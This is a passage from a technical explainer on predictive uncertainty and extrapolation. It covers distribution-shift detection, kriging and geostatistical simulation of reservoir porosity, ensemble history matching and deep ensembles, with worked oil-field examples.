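The importance weights can also hide an extrapolation when an input never varied in the training data. Suppose the commuter's log has a column for snow but no snowy days. Shuffling a column of zeros changes nothing, so snow gets an importance of zero, and the index for the first snowy day is no higher than for any other cold, wet day. A separate check for inputs that were constant, or nearly so, in the training data would catch this.

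### A classifier that tells old inputs from new

Another approach is to train a second model to predict whether a case comes from the training data or from the place of use. If it can't do better than chance, it has found no difference between the two sets of inputs, though another model might. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) trains such a classifier on half of each set and tests it on the other half. If the classifier gets 120 of 200 held-out cases right, the shift is probably real, since guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and neighbouring pixels of a map are not.

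*On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (Wang, Khodadadzadeh and Zurita-Milla, 2024) converts the classifier's AUC into a percentage dissimilarity. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random sample as more sample-like than a random prediction location. An AUC of 0.5, equivalent to guessing, becomes 0%, and a perfect AUC of 1 becomes 100%, so an AUC of 0.8 means 60% dissimilarity.

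They tested the measure on a simulated species map and a map of forest biomass in the Amazon. For each map, they made 1,000 prediction tasks by drawing samples from between 1 and all 100 of its subregions. Below about 30% dissimilarity, ordinary random cross-validation estimated the true error well. At 90% or more, all three kinds of cross-validation they tried, including two designed for spatial data, underestimated the error. The samples were then so alike that no way of splitting them could reproduce the difference between them and the rest of the map.

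A classifier compares groups, so it needs a batch of new cases and can't determine whether a single case is an extrapolation. It may also detect harmless differences. If the inputs include the date of each image, it can separate old from new perfectly even when the date has no effect on the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining true outcomes for the cases that the classifier most confidently labels as new, and checking the original model on those. For a forest map, that means sending a crew to those sites. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) also recommends checking that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated and that the groups overlap. These checks are especially important if the classifier will supply weights to correct a range for covariate shift.

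### When there are many inputs

A popular definition of extrapolation uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. With two input variables, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. A prediction is an extrapolation if its inputs fall outside the hull, and an interpolation otherwise.

When a model has many inputs, nearly every new point falls outside the convex hull of the training data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions: as *d* grows, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* data points. For 100 inputs, that is about 11 trillion. The paper also reports a test using an image-recognition network that represents each picture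 as 512 numbers. When only 10 of those numbers were used, 90% of test pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures, but this dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Image models do well on test pictures that fall outside the convex hull of their training data, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor sign of how a model will perform. This is a good argument against using the hull as an alarm, but it doesn't show that models predict well far from their data. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and were outside the hull only in a geometric sense. The hull also misses some extrapolations, since a point in a large gap between two clusters is inside it. With very few data, it is no use. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, a 2020 study, points out that almost no new case falls inside the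 hull once there are more inputs than observations, as with four wells and five inputs.

Distances can be poor indicators of extrapolation when a model has many inputs. With 100 independent, standardised inputs, two random cases are typically about 14 units apart, give or take one. Moving one case by five standard deviations in a single input raises that distance only to about 15. An unweighted distance therefore barely changes, even if that input is the one that matters.

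### Distances inside deep networks

Deep networks take in thousands of pixel values, so researchers usually measure distance in an embedding, the shorter list of numbers that the network computes from them. For image classifiers, the standard score is the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of the nearest class. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that this score's performance varied a lot between networks because the embeddings differ greatly in magnitude. Rescaling them all to the same magnitude improved performance consistently across 44 models.

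Better scaling can't restore information that the network didn't retain. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. In larger networks, irrelevant features lowered the method's AUC by more than ten percentage points on average. The useful features differed between kinds of unfamiliar image, so nobody could select them without knowing in advance which kind would appear.

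In maps made from satellite embeddings, a large embedding distance may mean that the land is unfamiliar, or only that it is far away. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.75 between embedding distance and distance on the ground for AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite images for each spot on land. For Tessera, a similar model, the correlation is about 0.4.

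Researchers are now extending the area of applicability to deep networks. *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning* (Görgen, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) compares several distance measures on embeddings and reports trade-offs between them. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) recoded AlphaEarth and Tessera embeddings into a longer list of features, few of which are active at any one place. They hoped that separating mixed-up concepts would make distances more meaningful. For each of two quantities, they held out 88 sets of places, increasingly far from the training data, and tested how well distance ranked the prediction errors.

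For tree height, the recoded distance ranked the errors better in 77 of the 88 tests with AlphaEarth and 75 with Tessera, but it didn't help for elevation. A random, untrained recoding did equally well for tree height on AlphaEarth, so the gain there did not depend on what the recoding had learned. Benson and colleagues call the method a research idea rather than a ready tool, and advise checking it against held-out errors for every new quantity.

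### What no check on inputs can see

These measures all use only inputs, so none can detect conditional shift. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) states that only covariate shift can be identified without outcomes from the place of use. At Wisting, a seismic reading from an undrilled sandstone could have a dissimilarity index of zero and still indicate poorer rock than the same reading would in a drilled one.

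*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that conditional shift is common in tables of measurements because important variables are often missing. It is rarer in image recognition, since people label a picture of a cat the same way everywhere.

Adding a missing variable sometimes helps. If geologists include the age of the sandstone as an input, they can see when it changes. But if every well so far has hit sandstone of the same age, the model can't learn the effect of age, and the geologists still need a well in the other sandstone or data from another field.

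## Deriving a range from spatial correlation

A distance check can flag a prediction as an extrapolation, but it doesn't produce a range. Geostatistics derives one from how quickly a quantity changes from place to place. In an oil field, the quantity might be porosity, the share of the rock's volume that is open space and can hold oil. The method grew out of the work of Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer, and the French mathematician Georges Matheron formalized it in the 1960s, as Mohammadi recounts in *Kriging and Gaussian processes* (2026). Practitioners first correct for clustered sampling, then measure how similarity fades with distance. They use that measurement to predict values away from the data, and finally simulate many versions of how the quantity might vary across the area.

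### Correcting for clustered wells

Companies drill where they expect good rock, so a plain average of the wells tends to be too high. Pyrcz (2024), in *Declustering to Correct Sampling Bias*, asks what would happen to anyone who proposed random sampling in the Gulf of Mexico at $150 million a well. He recommends leaving the drilling as it is and correcting the data. The usual correction, cell declustering, lays a grid over the map and gives each well the weight

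*w* = (1/*m*) × (*n*/*L*),

where *m* is the number of wells in that well's cell, *n* is the total number of wells and *L* is the number of cells that contain any. Suppose three wells in one cell have porosities of 24%, 25% and 26%, and two wells in cells of their own have 18% and 16%. The first three get a weight of 0.56 each and the other two get 1.67 each, so the mean falls from 21.8% to 19.7%.

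In Pyrcz's example of 270 samples from a square kilometre, declustering lowers the mean porosity from 18.4% to 16.0%. An estimate of oil volume based on the uncorrected mean would be about 15% too high.

The weights depend on the size of the cells. Every sample gets the same weight if the cells are so small that each holds one sample, or so large that one cell holds them all. When the clusters are in good rock, the convention is to choose the cell size that gives the lowest mean. In a webinar for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Pyrcz called the current way of choosing cell size "irrational and ad hoc". An alternative is to weight each well by the area closer to it than to any other well. Such weights can also make machine-learning models more accurate. In a test with 625 biased data sets, weighting the training data improved the accuracy of decision trees in most cases, and the gain was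 larger when the bias was worse.

No weighting can bring the mean below the lowest value in the data, so declustering fails if nobody has drilled the poor rock. It also leaves the mean unchanged when a field has four wells in four different cells.

### Measuring how similarity fades

The variogram describes how much two points tend to differ when they are a distance *h* apart:

γ(*h*) = ½ Var[*Z*(*x* + *h*) − *Z*(*x*)],

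where *Z*(*x*) is the porosity at *x*. To estimate it, geostatisticians collect all pairs of wells that are roughly *h* apart and average half their squared differences:

γ̂(*h*) = (1/(2*N*)) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)²,

where *N* is the number of pairs. They repeat this for several distances and fit a smooth curve to the results. The curve typically starts at the nugget, rises with distance, and levels off at a height called the sill. The distance over which it rises is the correlation length, which geostatisticians also call the range.

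If the mean and the variance are the same everywhere, the variogram and the covariance *C*(*h*) contain the same information, because γ(*h*) = *C*(0) − *C*(*h*). Suppose porosity has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and its covariance is 25 × exp(−*h*/500 m). The correlation between two points is then 0.82 if they are 100 metres apart, 0.37 at 500 metres and 0.14 at 1,000 metres.

Now suppose there are two wells, at 0 and 1,000 metres along a line, with porosities of 26% and 22%. Half the squared difference is 8, so that is the estimate from this one pair, whereas the true variogram at that distance is 21.6. An error that large is common. If differences follow a bell curve, an estimate from one pair has an 80% chance of falling between 0.3 and 58. Even four wells give only six pairs, spread over several distances. With so few wells, most of the variogram has to come from assumptions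 or from other fields.

Clustering distorts this step too, because most short-distance pairs come from the good rock. *Declustering of clustered preferential sampling for histogram and semivariogram inference* (2007) therefore recommends correcting the variogram as well as the mean. *Correcting spatial Gaussian process parameter and prediction variance estimation under informative sampling* (2021) tested two weighted estimates on simulated samples. They gave prediction variances at least as good as the unweighted estimate's in nearly every case, although one still gave variances that were too small under some sampling designs.

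The fitted curve matters a great deal for the width of the final range. Christianson, Pollyea and Gramacy (2022), in *Traditional kriging versus modern Gaussian processes for large-scale mining data*, took 20 noisy readings of a sine wave that runs between 0 and 4, and fitted the curve in three ways:

| Method | Estimated noise variance (true value 0.1) | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.145 | 0.14 |
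| By hand, ignoring distant pairs | 0.018 | 0.08 |
| Automatic least squares | 0.0001 | 23 |

The hand-fitted curve gave the most accurate predictions, but its 90% ranges contained only about half of the readings because it treated too little of the scatter as noise. Anyone who compared the methods by accuracy alone would have chosen the hand-fitted curve. The automatic fit was useless. This is one small data set, but it shows how much the results can depend on the curve fitting, which many practitioners do by eye.

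### Kriging between and beyond the wells

Kriging predicts the value at a new place as a weighted average of the data. If the mean *μ* is known, the prediction is

*ẑ* = *μ* + Σ *λ*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *μ*),

and the task is to find the weights *λ*ᵢ that minimise the expected squared error. Write *C*ᵢⱼ for the covariance between wells *i* and *j*, and *c*ᵢ for the covariance between well *i* and the new place. The expected squared error is then

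*C*(0) − 2 Σ *λ*ᵢ*c*ᵢ + ΣΣ *λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ.

Setting its derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives one equation per well, Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*λ*ⱼ = *c*ᵢ, or *λ* = *C*⁻¹*c* in matrix form. Putting these weights back into the expression gives the kriging variance:

*σ*² = *C*(0) − Σ *λ*ᵢ*c*ᵢ.

Take the point midway between the two wells, and suppose the mean porosity is known to be 20%. The midpoint has a correlation of 0.368 with each well, and the wells have a correlation of 0.135 with each other. Dividing both equations by the variance of 25 gives

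*λ*₁ + 0.135 *λ*₂ = 0.368
0.135 *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ = 0.368,

so each weight is 0.324. The prediction is 20 + 0.324 × 6 + 0.324 × 2 = 22.6%. The kriging variance is 25 × (1 − 2 × 0.324 × 0.368) = 19.0, so the standard deviation is 4.4 points. If errors follow a bell curve, the 80% range is 17.0% to 28.2%. Two wells half a kilometre away have narrowed the range by only about an eighth.

The weights would be 0.368 if the wells were independent. They are smaller because the wells provide partly redundant information, and twin wells drilled side by side would split the weight of a single well. Kriging therefore accounts for clustering automatically when it predicts a nearby point, but the assumed mean still needs declustering.

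At 3,000 metres, the nearer well gets a weight of 0.018 and the farther one gets zero. The wells therefore have almost no influence on the result, and the prediction of 20.0% and standard deviation of 5.0 points are the same as the mean and standard deviation used as inputs.

### When the mean is unknown

Nobody knows the mean porosity of an undeveloped field. If it is constant but unknown, the wells have to supply it, and the method is called ordinary kriging. Mohammadi gives the term that this adds to the variance. In terms of the weights above, it is

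(1 − Σ *λ*ᵢ)² × (error variance of the estimated mean).

The two wells average 24%, and the error variance of that average is 14.2, or a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Midway between the wells, the weights add up to 0.65, so only an eighth of the 14.2 is added. At 3,000 metres, nearly all of it is added.

The mean may also change across the field, for instance because the sand becomes muddier away from an ancient river mouth. Universal kriging estimates such a trend from the data and adds a term for the error in its coefficients. Astronomers use it too: *A geostatistical analysis of multiscale metallicity variations in galaxies [II]* (2022) applies it to the chemistry of gas clouds. In the porosity example, a straight line through the wells falls by 4 points per kilometre, but the standard deviation of that slope is 6.6 points per kilometre. The slope error is multiplied by the distance,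 so the error variance grows roughly with the distance squared:

| Place | Mean known to be 20% | Mean constant but unknown | Linear trend unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 22.6 ± 4.4 | 24.0 ± 4.6 | 24.0 ± 4.6 |
| 2,000 m | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 23.7 ± 5.9 | 18.0 ± 11.1 |
| 3,000 m | 20.0 ± 5.0 | 24.0 ± 6.2 | 14.0 ± 17.5 |
| 5,000 m | 20.0 ± 5.0 | 24.0 ± 6.3 | 6.0 ± 30.2 |

(Porosity in per cent, plus or minus one standard deviation.)

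The three assumptions give similar answers between the wells. At 3,000 metres the standard deviation is 5.0, 6.2 or 17.5 points, depending on the assumption, and two wells aren't enough to determine which is right. With the trend, the 80% range at that distance runs from −8% to 36%, although porosity can't be negative. The range is that wide because the data barely constrain the slope. Even so, it depends on the assumption that the trend is a straight line.

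More wells would help to estimate the slope more precisely, but the modeler would also have to decide how flexible to make the trend. Fuentes and Patterson warn that too rigid a trend leaves large-scale variation in the covariance, while too flexible a trend absorbs correlation that the covariance should capture.

### Why a smooth map misleads

A kriged map shows a best guess at every point, and these guesses vary less than the true porosity does. If the two-well exercise were repeated in many similar fields, the true porosity at the midpoint would have a standard deviation of 5 points, but the kriged value (with a known mean) would have a standard deviation of only 2.4. At 3,000 metres, the map would show about 20% in every field.

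Oil and water move fastest through connected streaks of permeable rock, and thin layers of tight rock can block them. A kriged map smooths away both the streaks and the layers, so a flow simulation that uses it will tend to show water sweeping the oil out too evenly. Pyrcz (2024), in *Kriging vs. Simulation, a 2D Map Example*, considers kriged maps suitable for showing trends but not for simulating flow.

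Volume estimates made from the map go wrong whenever there is a cut-off. If, for example, only rock with a porosity above 15% is worth producing, all the rock far from the wells seems to qualify, because the map shows 20% everywhere there. But with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 16% of that rock is below the cut-off. If the cut-off were 25%, the map would show no usable rock there, although about 16% would qualify.

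Simulation puts the missing variation back. A common method, sequential Gaussian simulation, works like this:

1. Transform the data so that they follow a bell curve.
2. Visit the cells of the map in random order, and krige each one from the wells and from the cells already filled.
3. Draw a random value from a bell curve with the kriged mean and variance, put it in the cell, and treat it as data from then on.
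4. When every cell is full, reverse the transformation.

The result is one realisation, and starting again with new random numbers gives another. All of them match the data at the wells. The third step makes neighbouring cells resemble each other. Suppose the computer draws 27% at the midpoint, where the kriged value was 22.6%. At 750 metres, the prediction is 22.0% from the two wells alone but rises to 24.0% when the simulated 27% is included, so a patch of good rock starts to form. In another realisation, the rock there may be poor.

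Each realisation is less accurate, point by point, than the kriged map. The realisations are useful as a set because each has a realistic amount of variation and the differences between them reflect the uncertainty that remains given the well data.

### The range of a total

Decisions often depend on a total or an average, such as the oil in a whole field. Adding up the cells in each realisation gives a set of totals, and the 10th and 90th percentiles of these totals are the P10 and P90. The realisations already include the correlation between errors in different cells, so there is no need to work out separately how those errors combine.

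People who start from a map of standard deviations often get the uncertainty of an average wrong. The average porosity between 3,000 and 5,000 metres, for instance, covers 200 cells of 10 metres, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be 5/√200 = 0.35 points, and if they were perfectly correlated, it would be 5 points. With the covariance in the example, it is 3.1 points, nearly nine times the figure for independent errors.

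*Uncertainty of spatial averages and totals of natural resource maps* (Wadoux and Heuvelink, 2023) explains why the calculation has to include the correlation. Wadoux also points to many prominent studies of natural resources and climate that averaged or added standard deviations or variances instead. Sialelli and colleagues note that ignoring the correlation has made published ranges much too narrow. They recommend block kriging, which calculates the variance of an average directly from the variogram. *From pixels to parcels* (2024) estimated forest biomass on plots of land in New York State, and for most plots the correlated part of the map error outweighed every other source of uncertainty, including the measurements and the choice of sample.

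An error in the mean is worse still for a total, because it is the same in every cell and so doesn't cancel out. Not knowing the mean raises the standard deviation from 5.0 to 6.2 points for a single point at 3,000 metres, and from 3.1 to 4.8 for the two-kilometre average. More than half of the variance in that average then comes from uncertainty about the mean. The mean therefore matters more than the details of the variogram when estimating a field's total volume.

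Block kriging works only for sums and averages. To get a range for oil production, engineers have to run each realisation through a flow simulator and look at the spread of results. Fuentes and Patterson recommend this for any model that takes a map as its input, since running the model once on the kriged map hides the uncertainty. If the field is already producing, engineers can also adjust the realisations to match its history.

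### The same model in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers know kriging as Gaussian-process regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. Conditioning the process on the data gives a mean and a variance at each new point, with the same formulas as kriging. If the mean of the process is known beforehand, the result is simple kriging. *Explaining and Connecting Kriging with Gaussian Process Regression* (Marinescu, 2024) also matches ordinary and universal kriging to their Gaussian-process equivalents.

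The two traditions differ in their assumptions. Kriging gives the best linear unbiased predictor whatever the shape of the distribution. But a variance alone doesn't determine a P10 or a P90, so anyone who turns it into a range has to assume a shape. A Gaussian process assumes a normal distribution from the start. Geostatisticians usually fit a variogram and work in two or three dimensions. Machine-learning researchers usually choose the covariance by maximum likelihood, picking the parameters that make the observed data most probable. They also use many more kinds of input, and measure distance between input values instead of between locations on a map.

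Unlike the disagreement between the trees of a random forest, the standard deviation of a Gaussian process grows as the inputs move away from the data. But it stops growing after a few correlation lengths unless the model includes an uncertain trend. Without such a trend, the range beyond that distance depends only on the assumed mean and variance, however unusual the new case is.

### What the variance leaves out

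For a given variogram, the kriging variance depends on where the wells are but not on the porosities measured in them. Engineers can therefore calculate how much a new well would narrow the range before they drill it. But two wells with porosities of 26% and 22% give the same variance as two wells in the same places with 38% and 10%, even though the second pair is a good reason to doubt that the standard deviation is 5 points.

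The formula also treats the variogram as known. Here is how the standard deviation in the example changes with the correlation length, if the mean is known:

| Correlation length | Midpoint between the wells | Average from 3,000 to 5,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 500 m | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 m | 2.5 | 4.1 |

A longer correlation length narrows the range at the midpoint, because the well data are more informative there, but widens the range of the average, because fewer errors cancel. So no correlation length is cautious for both estimates. Engineers who choose a short one to be safe at individual points will be overconfident about the average.

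The formula does not account for the geological concept. The variogram compares points two at a time, so winding channels can have much the same variogram as scattered patches, even though oil flows very differently through them. The sand may also end at a fault at 2,000 metres, which the two wells would not reveal. *Reservoir Forecast Quality* (2017), a conference abstract, finds that most modelling choices add little to forecast optimism compared with sparse data and human bias, but it makes an exception for gross errors in the layering or in how easily fluids flow through different parts of the rock.

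### Bayesian kriging

The standard remedy for an uncertain variogram is Bayesian kriging. It starts with a prior distribution for the mean, the variance and the correlation length, and updates it with the data. It then draws a set of parameters from the updated distribution, kriges with them, draws a value from the result, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the values includes the uncertainty about the parameters.

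In *A comparison between Bayesian and ordinary kriging based on validation criteria*, Wieskotten, Crozet and colleagues (2023) tested Bayesian kriging for mapping radioactivity in old nuclear buildings, where measurements are dangerous and few. They compared each method's average squared error with its predicted variance. In the smallest samples from a French reactor, the variances from ordinary kriging were typically off by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.2 for Bayesian kriging. In simulated fields, Bayesian kriging did better on most criteria with fewer than about 40 measurements, and slightly worse with more.

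The Bayesian method did not help when the model was wrong. It averages over the parameters of one family of curves and does not allow for the possibility that the family is wrong. Wieskotten and colleagues also sampled a smooth mathematical function that a random field described poorly. With 50 points or fewer, the Bayesian ranges tended to be worse than the ordinary ones. In another test, with 144 points and an unsuitable covariance curve, both methods predicted the values almost perfectly, but the ordinary variances were off by a factor of 2.5 and the Bayesian ones by a factor of 5.

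The other weakness is the prior, which Wieskotten and colleagues found hard to choose and sometimes very influential. Their smallest simulated samples had 16 points. With only two wells, the data barely change the prior distribution of the correlation length. Their tests also held out one measurement at a time while keeping its neighbours, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation.

### Scenarios and analogue fields

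To account for uncertainty about the geological concept, teams usually build several models and give each a probability. The concept can also affect the choice of simulation method. PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' online reference, distinguishes pixel-based simulation, which fills a grid cell by cell, from object-based simulation, which places whole shapes such as channels.

Suppose geologists give a 70% chance that the same sandstone continues to 3,000 metres, with a mean porosity of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points. They give a 30% chance that it turns into muddier rock, with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The combined mean is 16.4% and the standard deviation is 7.1 points. About 60% of the variance comes from the difference between the two scenarios, and generating more realisations of the first scenario would not reveal it. The combined mean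 also describes neither kind of rock well, so a decision-maker is better off seeing both scenarios.

The 70% is a judgement that can't be checked against the wells. The true scenario may also be missing from the list. If the scenarios all come from one team, they may differ less from one another than from another team's, as happened in the carbon-storage comparisons.

Analogue fields, which are developed fields with similar geology, can provide the mean, correlation length and typical trend when there are too few wells to estimate them. Suppose the mean porosity of such fields averages 20%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between fields. Combining this with the wells' average of 24%, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives a mean of 21.6% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The two-kilometre average then has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, compared with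 3.1 if the mean is known and 4.8 if it is unknown. The benefit could be much greater when the trend is unknown, because even a rough limit on its slope rules out the most extreme values at 3,000 metres.

This works only if the analogues are a fair sample. Companies develop the better discoveries and collect far more data on them, so the average of developed fields is probably too high for an undeveloped one. Teams can also choose their analogues, and *Production Forecasting Optimism* lists the "misuse" of analogue data among the human biases that favour development. *Reservoir Forecast Quality* recommends independent reviews by experienced staff who know how projects in similar geology turned out, but warns that companies may lose that knowledge in downturns. Writing down the selection rule before looking at the results would make wishful choices harder, but a reservoir as shallow as Wisting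 probably has few analogues to select from.

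## Building an ensemble that spans what is unknown

A set of realisations or geological scenarios is an ensemble, a group of models whose spread is used to measure uncertainty. Engineers also build ensembles from flow simulations, and machine-learning researchers from neural networks. An ensemble's spread reflects only what its builders allowed to vary. If the sand continues past 2,000 metres in every model, the predictions can be close together and all wrong.

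Suppose five models predict the same quantity. Each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and all five share an error with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because they rely on the same seismic interpretation. The shared error moves all the predictions by the same amount, so their spread is still about 1. An 80% range based on that spread is the average ± 1.28. But the average has an error variance of 2² + 1²/5 = 4.2, or a standard deviation of 2.05, so the range contains the true value about 47% of the time.

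Adding members barely helps. With a thousand, the individual errors would almost cancel out, but coverage would rise only to 48%. Without the shared error, the original range would cover more than 99%, but the five predictions would be just as far apart, so nobody can tell from the spread alone whether the members share an error.

### Fitting a reservoir ensemble to production data

Once a field is producing, engineers adjust their realisations until the simulated production agrees with the measurements, which they call history matching. A common tool is the ensemble smoother. Engineers draw many versions of the uncertain inputs, such as porosity and permeability, and run each version *x*ⱼ through a flow simulator to get predicted measurements *y*ⱼ. They then shift each version by

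*x*ⱼ(new) = *x*ⱼ + *C*ₓᵧ (*C*ᵧᵧ + *C*_dd)⁻¹ (*d*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ).

Here *C*ₓᵧ is the covariance between inputs and predictions, *C*ᵧᵧ is the covariance of the predictions, and *C*_dd is the covariance of the measurement errors. The vector *d*ⱼ is the measured data plus a random measurement error drawn separately for each member. As in kriging, the weights come from covariances, but engineers estimate these from the ensemble instead of a variogram.

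Evensen (2018), in *Accounting for model errors in iterative ensemble smoothers*, works through a case with one input, whose mean and variance both start at 1. The simulator predicts a measurement equal to the input, but the actual measurement is −1, with an error variance of 1. The update moves the mean a fraction 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 of the way to the measurement, from 1 to 0, and reduces the variance to 0.5.

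The formula treats the simulator as roughly linear, so one large step can give badly wrong results when it isn't. *Data-Space Inversion with Ensemble Smoother* (2019) reports that single-step smoothers gave researchers unreasonable matches in complex problems. A popular alternative, the ensemble smoother with multiple data assimilation (ES-MDA), takes several smaller steps and uses the same data in each. To avoid counting the data more than once, it multiplies the measurement-error variance by a factor αₖ in step *k*, with Σ 1/αₖ = 1. With four steps, each factor is usually 4, and the final variance in Evensen's example is still 0.5. Without the factors it would be 0.2, as if four independent instruments had all read −1.

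### Why the spread collapses

An ensemble collapses when its members become nearly identical although the data don't justify it. One cause is a small ensemble. Reservoir simulations are slow, which limits the number of members, and *Integrating Score-Based Diffusion Models with Machine Learning-Enhanced Localization for Advanced Data Assimilation* (2025) gives about 100 as typical. In an ensemble of that size, two unrelated quantities often have a correlation of about 0.1 by chance. The smoother uses this correlation as if it were real, so it adjusts inputs using measurements that contain no information about them, and the variance of those inputs shrinks. *An Ensemble Information Filter* (2025) explains that this loss of variance grows with the number of measurements.

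Silva, Seabra and Emerick (2025), in *Mitigating Loss of Variance in Ensemble Data Assimilation*, measured the loss on a version of the simulated PUNQ-S3 reservoir with 15 uncertain inputs and 1,530 measurements. They added five dummy inputs that had no effect on production and should therefore have kept all their variance. The table gives the percentage of the original variance that remained after ES-MDA, with and without a correction called localisation:

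| Members | Real inputs, uncorrected | Dummy inputs, uncorrected | Real inputs, localised | Dummy inputs, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 13 | 42 | 87 |
| 100 | 9 | 35 | 33 | 97 |
| 200 | 14 | 59 | 32 | 97 |
| 5,000 | 24 | 97 | – | – |

Without localisation, ranges for the real inputs were only about a third as wide with 50 members as with 5,000. Yet all these ensembles matched the production data about equally well, so a good match does not rule out collapse. *Distinguishing Signal from Noise in History Matching* (2016) notes that after a collapse, updates caused by noise are very hard to separate from those caused by information. Dummy inputs are an easy way to check, because any change in them must be noise.

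Engineers can also use the same data twice without noticing. Evensen (2021), in *Formulating the history matching problem with consistent error statistics*, points out that they usually feed measured production rates into the simulator, then compare its output with some of the same measurements. They allow for errors in the rates in the comparison but not in the simulation, which makes the predictions look too certain. Evensen proposes estimating the rate errors along with the reservoir inputs.

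Most applications also treat errors in successive measurements as independent. If a meter reads too high all year, twelve monthly readings contain little more information than one. In the example with one input, twelve readings with independent errors would reduce the variance from 1 to 0.08, but twelve that all share one error would reduce it only to 0.5.

### Localisation and inflation

Localisation multiplies each element of the update by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor usually falls with the distance between the input and the well, so a pressure reading can't alter the model's rock properties on the far side of the field. Engineers have to choose how quickly it falls, and some inputs, such as the compressibility of the rock, have no location.

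For those inputs, the factor can depend on the correlation *ρ* between input and measurement. One formula that Silva and colleagues use is

*r* = *ρ*² / [*ρ*² + (1 + *ρ*²)/*N*],

where *N* is the number of members. With 100 members, a correlation of 0.5 keeps 95% of its effect, 0.1 keeps half, and 0.02 keeps 4%. The formula calls for the true correlation, though, and engineers have only the estimate from the ensemble. A correlation that is 0.1 purely by chance would still keep half its effect.

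Silva and colleagues therefore trained a fast machine-learning model on the ensemble's own simulations, used it to generate 5,000 members, and computed better correlations from them. This is the localisation in the table. It nearly restored the variance of the dummy inputs, but with 50 members it left the real inputs with 42% of their variance, compared with 24% in the largest ensemble, so localisation can also make ranges too wide.

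Localisation also doesn't correct for using the data too many times. *Localization in Ensemble Kalman inversion* (2022) proves, under certain assumptions, that the variance of a localised ensemble still shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* if the updates continue for a time *t*.

Inflation widens the ensemble directly, by moving each member away from the mean:

*x*ⱼ(new) = *x̄* + α(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*) + *λ*ⱼ,

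where *λ*ⱼ is an optional random addition. *Characterizing viscoelastic materials via ensemble-based data assimilation of bubble collapse observations* (2020) gives 1.005 to 1.05 as the usual range for α and says it needs extensive tuning. Restoring the uncorrected 50-member ensemble to the variance of the largest one would take a total factor of about 2.8. If the members are nearly identical, stretching the small differences between them does little, as *Enhancement of Large Eddy Simulation for the prediction of an intake flow* (2025) warns.

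A single factor also can't correct errors that differ from place to place. *Inaccuracy of Ensemble-Based Covariance Propagation, Beyond Sampling Error* (2025) found large errors in the variance even with 4,000 members. It concludes that inflation may help where the ensemble has lost variance, but not where it has gained too much.

### When the simulator itself is wrong

Localisation and inflation mainly correct for having too few ensemble members. An error in the simulator affects every member, however many there are. History matching can make the consequences worse, because the smoother adjusts the inputs to reproduce the data and will distort them to compensate for the simulator's error.

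Rammay, Elsheikh and Chen (2019) demonstrated this with a simulated reservoir in *Quantification of prediction uncertainty using imperfect subsurface models with model error estimation*. They generated "true" production on a grid of 75 × 75 cells, then fitted models of only 5 × 5 cells to the first two years of it. When they treated the coarse model as perfect, its 95% ranges contained 6–11% of the data used for fitting and about 1% of the data from the next four years. At two wells the fit to past production was quite good, but the forecasts were wrong at every well.

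They then ran 100 pairs of fine and coarse simulations to learn how the coarse model typically errs. They described this error with a few curves and estimated the size of each curve together with the permeability. They added the remaining error to the measurement-error covariance, which kept the smoother from fitting the data more closely than the coarse model's accuracy justified. Coverage of the later data rose to 77–82%, and the average CRPS fell from about 467 to 170–187.

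That is a large improvement, though still short of 95%. The test was also easier than real use, because Rammay and colleagues learned the errors from the same kind of fine model that had produced the "true" data. Engineers working on a real field can compare a coarse simulator with a finer one, but this won't reveal errors that both share. The approach is more convincing when the error comes from a known approximation. *Accelerated training of deep learning surrogate models for surface displacement and flow* (2024), for example, includes the error of a neural network that replaces a slow simulator of carbon storage.

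### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same architecture and the same training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). For each input, every network predicts a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². Training minimises the average over the data of

½ log *σ*² + (*y* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²),

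where *y* is the actual outcome. The first term penalises a large predicted variance, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with it. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order, so the trained networks differ.

The total variance of the ensemble's prediction is

(average of the *σ*²) + (variance of the *μ*).

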